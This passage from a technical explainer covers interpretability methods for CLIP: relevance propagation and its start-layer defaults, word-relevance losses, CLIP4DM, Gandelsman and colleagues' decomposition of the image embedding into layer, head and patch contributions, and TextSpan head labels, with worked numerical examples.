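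The original notebook very probably has the same default. Three students at the University of Amsterdam built the Hugging Face demo on the authors' code, and are credited in the repository's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The demo's slider for the image encoder's start layer runs from 0 to 11 and begins at 11, the last layer. When the user selects ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers, the slider moves to 23, again the last layer. Towhee's default stays at 11, so on the same model it accumulates relevance over the last 13 layers. The demo and Towhee implement the same method, but with their default start layers they can produce different maps for the same image, text and model.

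A copy of the demo on Hugging Face describes the method as gradient-weighted attention rollout, which is accurate only if the user moves the slider. Paiss and colleagues describe an update over the attention layers but mention no start layer. A published result for "relevance propagation on CLIP" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies the layers used.

### Including earlier layers

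Starting one layer earlier gives the class token's row two further terms:

$$r_i = \bar A_{12}[0,i] + \bar A_{11}[0,i] + \sum_j \bar A_{12}[0,j]\,\bar A_{11}[j,i]$$

The first term is what the class token takes from patch $i$ in the last layer, and the second is what it took one layer earlier. The sum covers information that moved from patch $i$ to another token $j$ in layer 11 and then to the class token in layer 12. If a token over the grass contains information about a dog from other patches, the default map would highlight the grass, while the longer calculation assigns some of the relevance to the dog.

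Longer routes also make the map depend on the scale of the score again. Towhee differentiates the cosines multiplied by the temperature, which is about 100 in OpenAI's released models, so a two-step route gets about 100 times more weight relative to a single step than it would with the plain cosine. With the default start layer, the temperature doesn't change the drawn map, because it multiplies every patch's relevance by the same amount and the drawing code rescales the map.

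Huang and colleagues' weighted accumulation, introduced above as a way to balance a token's old content against what it draws through attention, also removes this dependence on scale. They multiply the token vectors $Y$ that enter the attention block by their gradients, do the same for the vectors $Y'$ that attention produces, and set

$$\alpha = \mathrm{avg}\!\left(\frac{(\nabla Y \odot Y)^+}{(\nabla Y \odot Y)^+ + (\nabla Y' \odot Y')^+}\right), \qquad \beta = 1 - \alpha$$

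The average runs over the whole matrix, so each layer has one $\alpha$ for all its tokens. Doubling the output doubles both parts of the fraction and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. Huang and colleagues also normalize the rows of $\bar A$, so the whole map stays the same. But this normalization gives a full row of relevance even to a token whose attention hardly affects the output, and only the layer-wide $\beta$ can reduce that relevance.

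Huang and colleagues tested this on CLIPmapper, which passes the outputs of frozen ViT-B/32 encoders to a small trained transformer. The version with eight self-attention layers scores 65.1% on the VQA test set, and the version with three layers that also use cross-attention between image and text scores 65.9%, compared with 72.5% for LXMERT. In perturbation tests on 10,000 held-out questions, they report an advantage over the ICCV rules when they masked words. When they masked image patches, the advantage they report is over attention rollout, which is weak support for using the weighting on image maps.

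Adding more layers does not always help. In the CVPR ablation on a supervised classifier, multiplying across all layers gave only a small gain over using the last one. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, 2024) recommends skipping the first few layers when explaining vision transformers. A sensible start layer for CLIP may lie between the two ends of the demo's slider, but users can keep the default instead of searching for it.

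### Isolated bright patches

These maps often show a few bright squares on a dark image. Each entry of $\bar A$ is multiplied by the attention weight, so a patch with a weight near zero gets almost no relevance, however large its gradient is. Such small weights are common because softmax exponentiates the query-key scores. A patch that scores 5 points below the best patch gets about 1/148 of its weight.

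Suppose a patch on a dog's head has an attention weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1, while one on its back has a weight of 0.004 and a gradient of 0.5. Their products are 0.06 and 0.002. After the map is rescaled to its highest value, the back is 3% as bright as the head and looks black. Averaging over attention heads fills in the dog only if they attend to different parts of it.

Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's softmax attention is extremely sparse, which they consider a possible reason why raw attention, rollout and relevance propagation all give unsatisfactory maps for CLIP. Their method, Grad-ECLIP, uses a loosened attention map in which more patches contribute. A sparse map can still be accurate for the last layer. If the class token's attention weight on a patch showing a dog's back is 0.004, the class token draws little from that patch in that layer. But the map is misleading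 if read as an account of the whole encoder, because information about the back may have reached the class token in an earlier layer or through another patch.

Some of the bright squares fall outside the object. Bousselham and colleagues observe that raw attention concentrates on a few spots, often in the background, and that relevance propagation has similar artifacts because it uses the same attention weights. In their example for the word "basket", the basket is only slightly brighter than the noise around it. They also argue that the tokens at such spots have gradients close to zero, which should remove them from any map that multiplies attention by its gradient, but a large enough attention weight can presumably make up for a small gradient. Later sections discuss the artifact tokens that may cause these spots.

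The same researchers ran into a related problem with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that replaces the class token with a pooling layer, in which a learned query attends to the final patch tokens. To run relevance propagation on it, they treated this layer as a transformer decoder, following DETR, and left out the residual term because the layer has no residual connection. Every method they tried highlighted some background regions regardless of the prompt. To remove these regions, they computed a second map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and set the original map to zero wherever the second exceeded 0.8. This check is also easy to run on CLIP maps, and it is useful there because we learn little about the text under study from a region that stays bright for an uninformative prompt.

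### Word relevance as a training signal

The text encoder's map shows which words the score depends on, and Paiss and colleagues used it to study and change that dependence. They give each word the highest relevance among its tokens. To compare parts of speech, they computed word relevance for all matching image-caption pairs in the MSCOCO validation set, divided each caption's values by the caption's maximum, and averaged the results. Nouns had a much higher average than any other part of speech, including adjectives and prepositions. Paiss and colleagues think this is why image generators guided by CLIP often ignore positions stated in the prompt.

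Part of the noun advantage could come from English word order. A text token cannot attend to later tokens, so in "purple hair" the token for "hair" can take in information from "purple", but not the reverse. If the end-of-text token gets the colour information from "hair", a relevance map of the last layer attributes all of it to "hair". Accumulating relevance over more layers should assign some of it back to "purple".

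Paiss and colleagues argue that CLIP's score often rests on only some of the meaningful words, and that optimizing an image or a prompt for a high score exploits this. They therefore add a term to the training loss that rewards relevance on the words that matter. Their first application is CoOp, a method that replaces the hand-written template around a class name with learned vectors. With one training image per class, CoOp tends to learn vectors that describe the particular image. The added loss uses the ratio

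$$S(c) = \frac{\text{highest relevance of a word in the class name } c}{\text{summed relevance of all other words}}$$

and pushes it up for the correct class and down for the others.

With 16 learned vectors, the loss raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.7% to 67.1% on ViT-B/16 and from 57.6% to 62.6% on ViT-B/32. But hand-written templates, which need no training images, already reach 66.7% and 62.1%, so the loss mostly recovered accuracy that CoOp had lost by overfitting. On ViT-B/16, the gain also shrank with more training data, from 3.4 points with one image per class to 1.8 with two and 0.7 with four. The loss also helped CLIP models with convolutional image encoders, since their text encoder is still a transformer.

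The second application edits photographs of faces. StyleCLIP searches for an image that stays close to the original and has a high CLIP score with a prompt. For "a person with purple hair", it coloured the person's shirt and the background. Paiss and colleagues added a reward for the relevance of "purple" and "hair". They then asked 46 people to rate the results of both methods from 1 to 5, using only cases where the two methods gave different images. With the added reward, the rating for matching the prompt rose for all four prompts, for example from 1.17 to 2.29 for purple hair and from 2.92 to 4.28 for "a man with a beard". The rating for preserving the person's identity fell for all four. Paiss and colleagues say StyleCLIP was rated better on identity because it tends to leave the image almost unchanged when it fails.

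Compound nouns are a clear example of neglect. Given the prompt "a photo of a strawberry muffin", FuseDream, an image generator guided by CLIP, started its search from ten images that all showed strawberries, and the result was shaped like a strawberry. Paiss and colleagues also used the relevance of neglected nouns to choose the starting images. Their version received 86.6% of the votes on seven prompts with compound nouns, and the majority preferred it for 33 of the study's 53 prompts.

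Their last application uses the image map instead of the word map. The user draws a box for each object, and the loss rewards overlap between the box and the relevance map for that object's name. The two baselines black out everything outside the box before computing the CLIP score, and one of them also uses the score of the full image. On 100 layouts from MSCOCO with four random seeds each, the relevance loss reached a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 63.4%, compared with 46.4% and 48.3% for the better baseline. Both measures favour the method because they are computed from the same type of relevance map that the loss optimized. In a more independent check, the object detector DETR found the requested objects in their boxes with an average precision of 26.2, against 8.0 and 5.4 for the baselines. Moving the relevance into a box therefore tends to move the object there too, which suggests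 that the map has something to do with how the score arises.

### Negative relevance and mismatched words

Standard relevance propagation clips negative values to zero, so it cannot show which words lower the match score, such as "snowboard" when an image of a skier has the caption "a man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope". Nam, Im and colleagues (2024) modified the method to find such words in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*. Their version, CLIP4DM, keeps the negative products of attention and gradient. It averages the last three layers of the text encoder instead of multiplying layers together, because the product of two negative entries would be positive. CLIP4DM then averages the values of each word's tokens and flags words whose average falls below a small negative threshold.

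The evaluation uses five benchmarks. In FOIL and nocaps-FOIL, each wrong caption has one object replaced by a similar one, and the method must identify the wrong word. HAT contains 400 captions in which people marked captioning models' errors. SeeTRUE-Feedback covers several types of image-text mismatch, and a language model judges whether the predicted words agree with the annotation. Rich-HF contains 955 prompts with generated images and labels for each word. Among the comparison methods, CHAIR relies on object annotations, and ALOHa combines several models with human reference captions.

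| Benchmark | Measure (higher is better) | CLIP4DM, ViT-B/32 | CLIP4DM, ViT-H/14 | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | Wrong word found | 0.732 | 0.836 | CHAIR 0.790, ALOHa 0.400 |
| nocaps-FOIL | Wrong word found | 0.603 | 0.716 | ALOHa 0.452, CHAIR 0.144 |
| HAT | A wrong object found | 0.193 | 0.348 | ALOHa 0.203, CHAIR 0.067 |
| SeeTRUE-Feedback | Agreement with annotation | 0.605 | 0.660 | MiniGPT-v2 0.560, fine-tuned PaLI 0.785 |
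| Rich-HF | F1 over words | 0.398 | 0.427 | ALOHa 0.344, fine-tuned model 0.439 |

These are good results for a method that needs no extra training, and the larger model does better throughout, but they depend on the threshold. On Rich-HF, lowering it from −0.00001 to −0.00005 raised the larger model's precision from 0.365 to 0.487 but cut its recall from 0.516 to 0.231. Nam and colleagues also combine the flagged words with the CLIP score to judge whole captions. On nocaps-FOIL, this raised the larger model's average precision from 0.722 to 0.794 but made almost no difference for ViT-B/32 (0.692 and 0.690).

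The ablations all used nocaps-FOIL with ViT-H/14. Attention times gradient found the wrong word in 71.6% of captions, compared with 42.3% for the gradient alone. Discarding the positive products lowered the 71.6% only slightly, to about 70%. Using several layers worked much better than using the last one, so the ported code's default start layer would be a poor choice for this task. Negative values seem less useful on the image side, where Bousselham and colleagues' own gradient-based method did worse in perturbation tests when it kept them.

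Nam and colleagues also tried deleting each word in turn and choosing the one whose removal raised the score most. This method identified the incorrect word in 56.6% of captions and was about ten times slower. Because deletion directly measures a word's effect on the score, the result weakens the case for treating CLIP4DM's accuracy as proof of faithfulness. A relevance value can be better at finding a factual error than at predicting the effect of deleting the word. Deletion also leaves an ungrammatical caption, which may change the score for reasons unrelated to the image.

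CLIP4DM works best on nouns, with an F1 of 0.393 on Rich-HF, followed by proper nouns (0.312) and verbs (0.301). It does worse on adjectives and adverbs (both 0.258), prepositions (0.177) and numbers (0.132). It also tends to miss errors about backgrounds and small objects. Nam and colleagues attribute these failures to CLIP's known weaknesses, which would fit the low relevance of adjectives and prepositions on MSCOCO. If a wrong number barely changes the score, an accurate explanation of the score will give that number a value near zero.

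## Splitting the image embedding into layer, head and patch contributions

Gandelsman and colleagues (ICLR 2024) write CLIP's image embedding as a sum of vectors, one for every combination of layer, attention head and source token, plus a few terms that belong to no patch. The inner product of each vector with the text embedding measures how much that vector adds to the CLIP score. These contributions add up to the score, unlike the values from relevance propagation, which rank patches and words. The calculation needs no gradients because it uses only values the network computes while producing the embedding.

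### Unrolling the residual stream

The class token's residual stream ends as its starting vector plus everything the layers have added to it. If $a^l$ is the output of the attention block in layer $l$ and $f^l$ is the output of the MLP block, then

$$z_0^L = z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f^l$$

The sum holds even though the attention and MLP blocks are non-linear, because $a^l$ and $f^l$ are the blocks' actual outputs for this image.

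The attention terms split further. In practice, the network computes the heads separately, joins their outputs end to end into one long vector, and multiplies this vector by an output matrix. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, spell out why this equals a sum over heads. They cut the output matrix into one block per head. Each block multiplies only its own head's part of the long vector, so the whole product is the sum of the separate products. Combining a head's block with its value matrix gives the value-output matrix $W^{l,h}$, and the attention output becomes

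$$a^l = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h}\, u_i^l$$

These are the vectors $m_{h,i}$ from the first section, with an added index for the layer. Index 0 is the class token, $N$ is the number of patches, and $u_i^l$ is the state of token $i$ after the normalization at the block's input. The formula omits the block's constant bias vectors. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) divides the output bias equally among the terms.

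The projection matrix $P$ carries each term into the space that images and texts share. Leaving the final layer normalization aside for now, the result is

$$v = P z_0^0 + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_{l} P f^l, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h}\, u_i^l$$

Taking the inner product with the text embedding $\hat t$, scaled to length one, and dividing by the length of $v$ gives the CLIP score:

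$$s = \frac{1}{\|v\|}\left(\hat t \cdot P z_0^0 + \sum_{l,h,i} \hat t \cdot c_{i,l,h} + \sum_{l} \hat t \cdot P f^l\right)$$

All terms share the factor $1/\|v\|$, so Gandelsman and colleagues leave it out and compare the inner products directly.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to ViT-L/14, which has 384 heads. Each head draws on 256 patches and the class token, so the sum has 98,688 attention terms, plus 24 MLP terms and one term for the initial class token. To make the result readable, researchers add up the attention terms in groups. Adding over tokens gives one contribution per head, and adding over layers and heads gives one per patch.

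Gentile and colleagues' work implies that each term can be split again. They apply singular value decomposition to $W^{l,h}$, which writes it as a sum of simpler matrices. Each of these takes a token's component along one direction, multiplies it by a fixed strength, and writes the result along another direction. A head of ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs of directions. The directions depend only on $W^{l,h}$, so they are the same for every image, but the amount the head writes along each one also depends on the tokens and the attention weights.

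### The final layer normalization

The actual embedding is $v = P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_0^L)$, and the standard deviation in the normalization depends on all the terms together. Gandelsman and colleagues measure the mean and standard deviation of the final class token during the forward pass and then treat both as fixed numbers. If these are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the learned vectors are $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, then

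$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot x - (\mu g - \beta), \qquad g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

Multiplying by $g$ rescales each entry of $x$, so they absorb $g$ into the projection matrix, which becomes $P_g = P\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$. The remaining constant doesn't come from any particular component. They share it equally among the $n = LH(N+1)$ attention terms:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P_g\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h}\, u_i^l - \frac{1}{n}\,P(\mu g - \beta)$$

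Every patch total receives the same share of the constant, and so does every head total. The sharing therefore doesn't affect how patches or heads rank, but it shifts the totals relative to zero, which can change whether a patch with a small contribution counts for or against the text. Balasubramanian and colleagues use a slightly different convention that spreads the mean over all the terms of the sum, including the MLPs.

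The mean can also be treated more precisely, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. When Gentile and colleagues prepare the weights for their analysis, they adjust each output matrix so that each head's output has mean zero. Subtracting the mean later then doesn't change that output.

The way the mean is divided among the terms can change their apparent contributions. Suppose the final class token is the sum of two terms, $(4, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. The total is $(4, 0)$, with mean 2, and subtracting the mean leaves $(2, -2)$. Sharing the mean equally subtracts 1 from every entry of both terms and gives $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, -3)$, which look like opposing contributions. Subtracting each term's own mean gives $(1, -1)$ for both. Both methods give terms that add up to $(2, -2)$. Using each term's own mean is arguably better, because layer normalization removes whatever a component adds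 equally to all entries, and that part shouldn't count toward the component's contribution.

### What the sum holds fixed

The sum of all the terms equals the image embedding up to rounding error. But the standard deviation, the attention weights, the token states and the length of $v$ all come from one forward pass on one image, so a contribution describes how the embedding was composed in that pass, not what it would be if a component or a patch were missing.

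A head's contribution in the decomposition can differ greatly from the effect of removing that head. Suppose the image embedding is $(3, 4)$, the text embedding is $(1, 0)$, and one head contributes $(0, 3)$ to the image embedding. The score is $3/5 = 0.6$, and the head's contribution to it is 0 because its inner product with the text is 0. Without the head, the image embedding would be $(3, 1)$, with a length of about 3.16, and the score would rise to about 0.95. The head therefore lowers the score by turning the embedding away from the text, but the decomposition doesn't attribute this effect to the head because it enters only through the factor $1/\|v\|$. This doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, because the length is the same for every class name and doesn't change which class scores highest.

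The standard deviation raises the same problem. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a study of language models, compares two ways of measuring a component's direct effect on the output. One keeps the normalization statistics from the original pass, as Gandelsman and colleagues do. The other subtracts the component from the final residual stream and recomputes the statistics. The two measurements can differ only in models with layer normalization. For CLIP the difference should be smaller than this suggests, because the cosine does not depend on vector length. If $\beta$ were zero, $\sigma$ would only scale $v$ and would cancel out of the score.

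A bigger limitation is that the sum treats the attention weights and token states as fixed. If someone painted over a patch, the softmax would redistribute its attention weight among the other tokens, and every later layer would receive different inputs, but the sum doesn't include these changes. The token state $u_i^l$ also contains whatever earlier layers have mixed into it. As Balasubramanian and colleagues point out, the token in a contribution is an input to the component, not a part of the input image.

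One could also write $u_i^l$ as a sum of what each earlier component added to token $i$. That would give higher-order terms, such as the contribution of a head in layer 18 through a head in layer 22. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their method could in principle return such terms, but they restrict it to direct contributions because the number of terms grows very quickly. They consider the higher-order terms essential for a complete picture of the model.

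### An example with two heads

For an image with two patches and an encoder with two heads, A and B, each table entry is the inner product $\hat t \cdot c_{i,l,h}$ of the text embedding with the contribution from patch $i$ through head $h$ in layer $l$.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Head B | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Patch total | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

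The head totals and the patch totals both sum to 0.16, and head A contributes nearly all of it. Head A gets six times as much from patch 1 as from patch 2, while head B's contribution from patch 1 is negative. These differences cancel in the patch totals, which are equal, so a heatmap of those totals would be flat, as if the network didn't distinguish between the patches.

A flat heatmap can thus result from heads that cancel each other out, and a head whose total is near zero may still change the map a lot. Dropping head B would lower the total by only 0.02, but it would change the patch values from 0.08 and 0.08 to 0.12 and 0.02. The individual entries are therefore needed to see whether the heads agree about a patch. Gandelsman and colleagues examine them with a separate heatmap for each head, which they use to check text labels for the head's output.

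### The patch heatmap

Adding the attention terms over layers and heads gives the patch contribution, and its inner product with the text gives the value that the heatmap places over patch $i$:

$$c_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{map}_i(t) = \hat t \cdot c_i$$

The paper that presents this map also presents TextSpan, a separate algorithm that describes a head's outputs with a list of short texts. Some later papers call the map TextSpan, but the algorithm is not used to compute it.

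The vectors $c_i$ don't depend on the text, so the network needs to process the image only once. A map for a new text then takes one inner product per patch, whereas relevance propagation needs a new backward pass. The map can contain negative values because the formula doesn't clip them. Balasubramanian and colleagues colour positive regions red and negative ones blue in their heatmaps.

Raw maps of this kind contain a part that has little to do with the text. Gandelsman and colleagues remove it by computing the heatmap for the descriptions of all ImageNet classes, averaging these maps, and subtracting the average from the map they want to show. Because the map is linear in the text, this is the same as subtracting the average text embedding $\bar t$ first:

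$$\mathrm{map}_i(t) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{map}_i(t_k) = (\hat t - \bar t)\cdot c_i$$

where $K$ is the number of class descriptions $t_k$. Suppose a patch on a dog contributes 0.05 to "an image of a dog" and a patch of empty sky contributes 0.06. If their averages over all classes are 0.01 and 0.05, subtraction leaves 0.04 for the dog and 0.01 for the sky, and the order reverses. The patch of sky was raising the score of every class name.

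This probably helps because of the geometry of CLIP's embeddings. Gentile and colleagues describe the known modality gap, in which image and text embeddings cluster in two separate narrow cones. All text embeddings therefore share a large component that doesn't distinguish one text from another. When Gentile and colleagues compare a head's output directions with texts, they subtract the average image embedding on the image side and the average text embedding on the text side. Subtracting the average heatmap makes only the text-side correction.

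After the subtraction, the map shows what makes the image fit the text better than it fits an average ImageNet class. Its values no longer add up to the score of the text alone, and they depend on which classes went into the average. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so its average text is weighted towards dogs, and the subtraction presumably removes some of the evidence for "dog" along with the background. Users working with medical or satellite images may want to average a different set of texts.

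Gandelsman and colleagues also compare two texts directly by subtracting one heatmap from the other:

$$\mathrm{map}_i(t_1) - \mathrm{map}_i(t_2) = (\hat t_1 - \hat t_2)\cdot c_i$$

The difference map shows which regions make the image more similar to one text than to the other. In their examples, these are the parts that only one text mentions. Whatever the texts share cancels out, including most of the effect of a template such as "a photo of". This map is often the more useful one for studying a classifier's mistakes, because a classifier chooses between class names. If $t_1$ is the predicted class and $t_2$ is the correct class, bright regions raised the wrong class's score relative to the correct one's. A region that supports both classes equally gets a value of zero, even if it contributes a lot to each score.

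### The terms the heatmap leaves out

The heatmap uses only the attention terms that come from patches. On the project page for their paper, Gandelsman and colleagues write the image embedding as a sum over layers, heads and patches alone. This is an approximation, because the full sum also contains the initial class token, the MLP outputs, and the attention terms that come from the class token itself.

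Leaving out the initial class token loses almost no information about the image, because the token starts from the same learned vector for every image and its term $P_g z_0^0$ varies only through the scale $g$. By contrast, an MLP block's output can depend on every patch, because the block processes the class token after attention has moved image content into it. The block's non-linearity prevents a simple division of that output among the patches. The class token's attention to itself is also hard to divide among patches, because the token already contains a mixture of what it collected in earlier layers.

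Gandelsman and colleagues tested how much these terms affect zero-shot accuracy by mean-ablating them on the ImageNet validation set. They used OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP trained on the LAION-2B dataset.

| Model | Unchanged | Class token's attention to itself averaged | MLP terms averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 69.37 | 67.04 | 67.32 |
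| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.38 | 74.12 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.89 | 76.30 | 76.29 |

Averaging both kinds of term causes a loss of 1.4 to 2.9 points. This supports leaving them out when explaining differences between images, at least for the two larger models. The loss for ViT-B/16 is about twice that for ViT-L/14, so heatmaps for ViT-B/16 probably miss more.

But the mean-ablation test doesn't show that the omitted terms are a small part of the CLIP score, because mean-ablation keeps each term's average and the heatmap drops the whole term. If the patch contributions to a score of 0.25 add up to 0.16, for example, the other 0.09 might come from MLP terms that are nearly the same for every image. Replacing those terms with their averages would hardly affect accuracy, but the heatmap would account for less than two thirds of the score. An absolute statement such as "this patch supplied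 a third of the score" therefore requires the omitted terms too, and a published heatmap could include their sum.

The accuracies also concern direct contributions only, so the table gives no reason to think that the network could do without its MLPs.

### Other image encoders

Deriving the sum by hand works for a standard vision transformer but is laborious for variants that pool or merge tokens between layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues automate the derivation with an algorithm that starts at the final representation and works backwards through the operations that produced it. At each linear operation, it divides the result among the inputs. When it reaches a non-linear operation, it stops and keeps that operation's output as one term.

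Most of the encoders that Balasubramanian and colleagues study, such as DINO and Swin, have no paired text encoder, so their components' contributions can't be compared directly with text embeddings. The authors therefore train a linear map for each component that carries its contribution into CLIP's space. They encourage each map to be close to a rotation, so that it preserves the relative sizes of the features in a contribution. For DeiT, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the mapped contributions add up to a vector whose average cosine distance from CLIP's own embedding is 0.17, so a heatmap made this way explains the model only approximately. CLIP's transformer doesn't need these maps, because its own projection $P$ already takes contributions into the space shared with text.

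CLIP's convolutional image encoders are hard to decompose by layer. Like a vision transformer, a ResNet adds the output of each block to a running total, but it then applies ReLU to the sum. If one block has produced 3 and the next adds −2, ReLU leaves the total of 1 unchanged. Applying ReLU to the two parts separately would give 3 and 0, which don't add up to 1. The contributions of earlier blocks therefore can't be read directly from the final output.

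Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, restrict the decomposition to what comes after the last ReLU. Ordinary ResNets average the final grid of features, but CLIP's version uses an attention-pooling layer. This layer treats the $K$ grid positions as tokens $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ and places a class token $z_0$ in front of them, which is simply their average. After adding position embeddings, it runs one round of multi-head attention and returns only the output for the class token. Written with the matrices on the left, as above, the image embedding is

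$$v = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i^h\, W^h z_i$$

where $a_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives token $i$. The value-output matrix $W^h$ leads straight into the space shared with text, so no separate projection is necessary. Adding over tokens gives a contribution for each head, and the inner product of $a_i^h W^h z_i$ with a text gives a heatmap for each head.

This sum is more complete than the one for the transformer. Attention pooling has no residual connection, no MLP and no final layer normalization, so apart from constant bias vectors there are no terms to leave out. Even the class token's term can go back to the positions it came from. Since $z_0$ is an average, and ignoring position embeddings, position $i$ contributes

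$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(a_i^h + \frac{a_0^h}{K}\right) W^h z_i$$

to the embedding. In a vision transformer nothing comparable is possible, because by the last layers the class token is no longer a simple average of anything.

However, the sum covers only one layer, and $z_i$ already combines the effects of all the convolutional processing before it. The features at one grid position therefore draw on a large area of the image. The grid is also coarse. ResNet CLIP shrinks the image by a factor of 32, compared with 16 for ViT-B/16, so a 384-pixel image has 12 × 12 positions instead of 24 × 24. Bu and Gandelsman also found that the class token always attends very strongly to the last image token, in the bottom-right corner of the grid, so a bright spot there may have little to do with what the photograph shows in that corner.

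The final features permit one more split. Each number in $z_i$ is the activation of one neuron in the last convolutional block, and each neuron has its own column $W^h_n$ in a head's matrix. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is therefore

$$r^{n,h} = \left(\sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i^h\, z_{i,n}\right) W^h_n$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so for every image the contribution points along the same line, and only its size and sign vary. Bu and Gandelsman confirmed this on RN50x16, where replacing every neuron-head contribution with its projection onto one direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%. A neuron's total over all heads mixes the columns of 48 matrices, and keeping one direction per neuron reduced accuracy to 66.9%, while keeping four brought it back to 70.0%. A fixed direction is easier to compare with texts, and Bu and Gandelsman use this to label neuron-head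 pairs and to select the pairs that matter for a class when segmenting images.

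## What individual attention heads contribute to the score

A head contribution is the amount one attention head adds to a single CLIP score. Gandelsman and colleagues use TextSpan to find out what a head responds to in general. TextSpan searches for short texts that account for how the head's contributions vary over many images.

### How TextSpan chooses its texts

Let $c_1, \ldots, c_K$ be one head's contributions for $K$ images and $\bar c$ their average. A set of texts $\mathcal{T}$ explains the variance

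$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - \bar c)\right\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the embeddings of those texts. There is no formula for the best set of $m$ texts, so TextSpan picks them greedily, one at a time.

1. It stacks the head's contributions as the rows of a matrix $C$ and the embeddings of the candidate texts as the rows of a matrix $R$. It projects the texts onto the span of the contributions, which removes whatever the head cannot express.
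2. It takes the inner product of every text with every contribution and picks the text whose inner products vary most across the images.
3. It subtracts from every row of $C$ and $R$ the component along the chosen text.
4. It returns to step 2 until it has $m$ texts.

The subtraction keeps the list from filling with near-synonyms. Suppose a head's contributions for four images are $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the candidates are "red" at $(1,0)$, "maroon" at $(0.8,0.6)$ and "striped" at $(0,1)$. The variances are 4.5, 3.06 and 0.5, so TextSpan picks "red" first. The subtraction then reduces "maroon" to $(0,0.6)$, with a variance of 0.18, but leaves "striped" at 0.5, so TextSpan picks "striped" next.

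Variance does not depend on sign, so a text can rank first because the head moves many image embeddings away from it. The label therefore identifies an axis along which the head's output varies, and the head may move embeddings in either direction along it.

Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for generic image characteristics, one per phrase, to use as candidate texts. After looking at the results, they asked for more examples of the patterns they had found, such as further colours and letters, which brought the pool to 3,498 descriptions. These additions make it more likely that the texts listed for a head all describe the same property, since a head that varies with colour can only get five colour texts if the pool has enough of them.

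One test of whether the texts capture what matters was to replace each head's contribution in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with its projection onto that head's 60 texts, and to mean-ablate all the other attention layers and the MLPs. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% for the intact model to 72.77%, and mean-ablating the MLPs accounts for part of that drop.

This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because the output of a ViT-L/14 head spans only 64 dimensions and almost any 60 different texts cover most of that space. The comparison between pools is more informative. At every list length from 10 to 60, the generated descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did. A pool of 28,767 descriptions written for the ImageNet classes preserved even more with short lists, but about the same as the general pool at 60 texts per head.

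### Head roles and per-head heatmaps

For some heads, the first few texts have an obvious theme. In the table, L22H1 means head 1 of layer 22. Layers and heads are both numbered from zero, so the last layer of ViT-L/14 is layer 23.

| Head | Apparent role | Examples from its top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| L21H11 | Places | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L22H1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch"; "A sphere" |
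| L22H7 | Seasons | "Crisp autumn leaves"; "A photo taken in the summer" |
| L22H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V"; "A photo with the letter T" |
| L22H11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color"; "Image with a red color" |
| L23H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "The number fifteen" |
| L21H4 | None | "An image with dogs"; "Ancient castle walls" |
| L20H5 | None | "Urban nostalgia"; "A photo with the letter K" |

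There is also a texture head, whose texts mention pointillism, woven baskets and barcodes. The paper lists it as L23H12 in one table and L22H0 in another, so anyone ablating it should rerun TextSpan first. Four heads in layers 21 and 22 have text lists made up mostly of colours and tones, so removing one "colour head" would leave others that respond to colour.

Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels by retrieving the images for which a head's contribution is most similar to that head's top text. In most cases the images fit the description. They also used individual heads to search for similar images, comparing two images by the inner product of the head's contributions to each. For a black-and-white object, a colour head returned other black-and-white objects, while a search with a counting head returned pictures of two things.

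Splitting a head's contribution by patch gives a heatmap for that head and one text:

$$\mathrm{map}_i^{l,h}(t) = \hat t \cdot c_{i,l,h}$$

For one photograph, the text with the largest coefficient at L22H13, a head whose list consists of places, was "Photo taken in Paris, France". The patches that contributed most to this direction showed the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, regions with triangles contributed most to a direction labelled "isosceles triangle". TextSpan chooses its texts from the head's totals and never uses patch positions, so the algorithm does not force the patches that contribute most to match the label. The agreement is therefore meaningful, but the published cases are examples, with no count of how often the match fails.

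### The Waterbirds test

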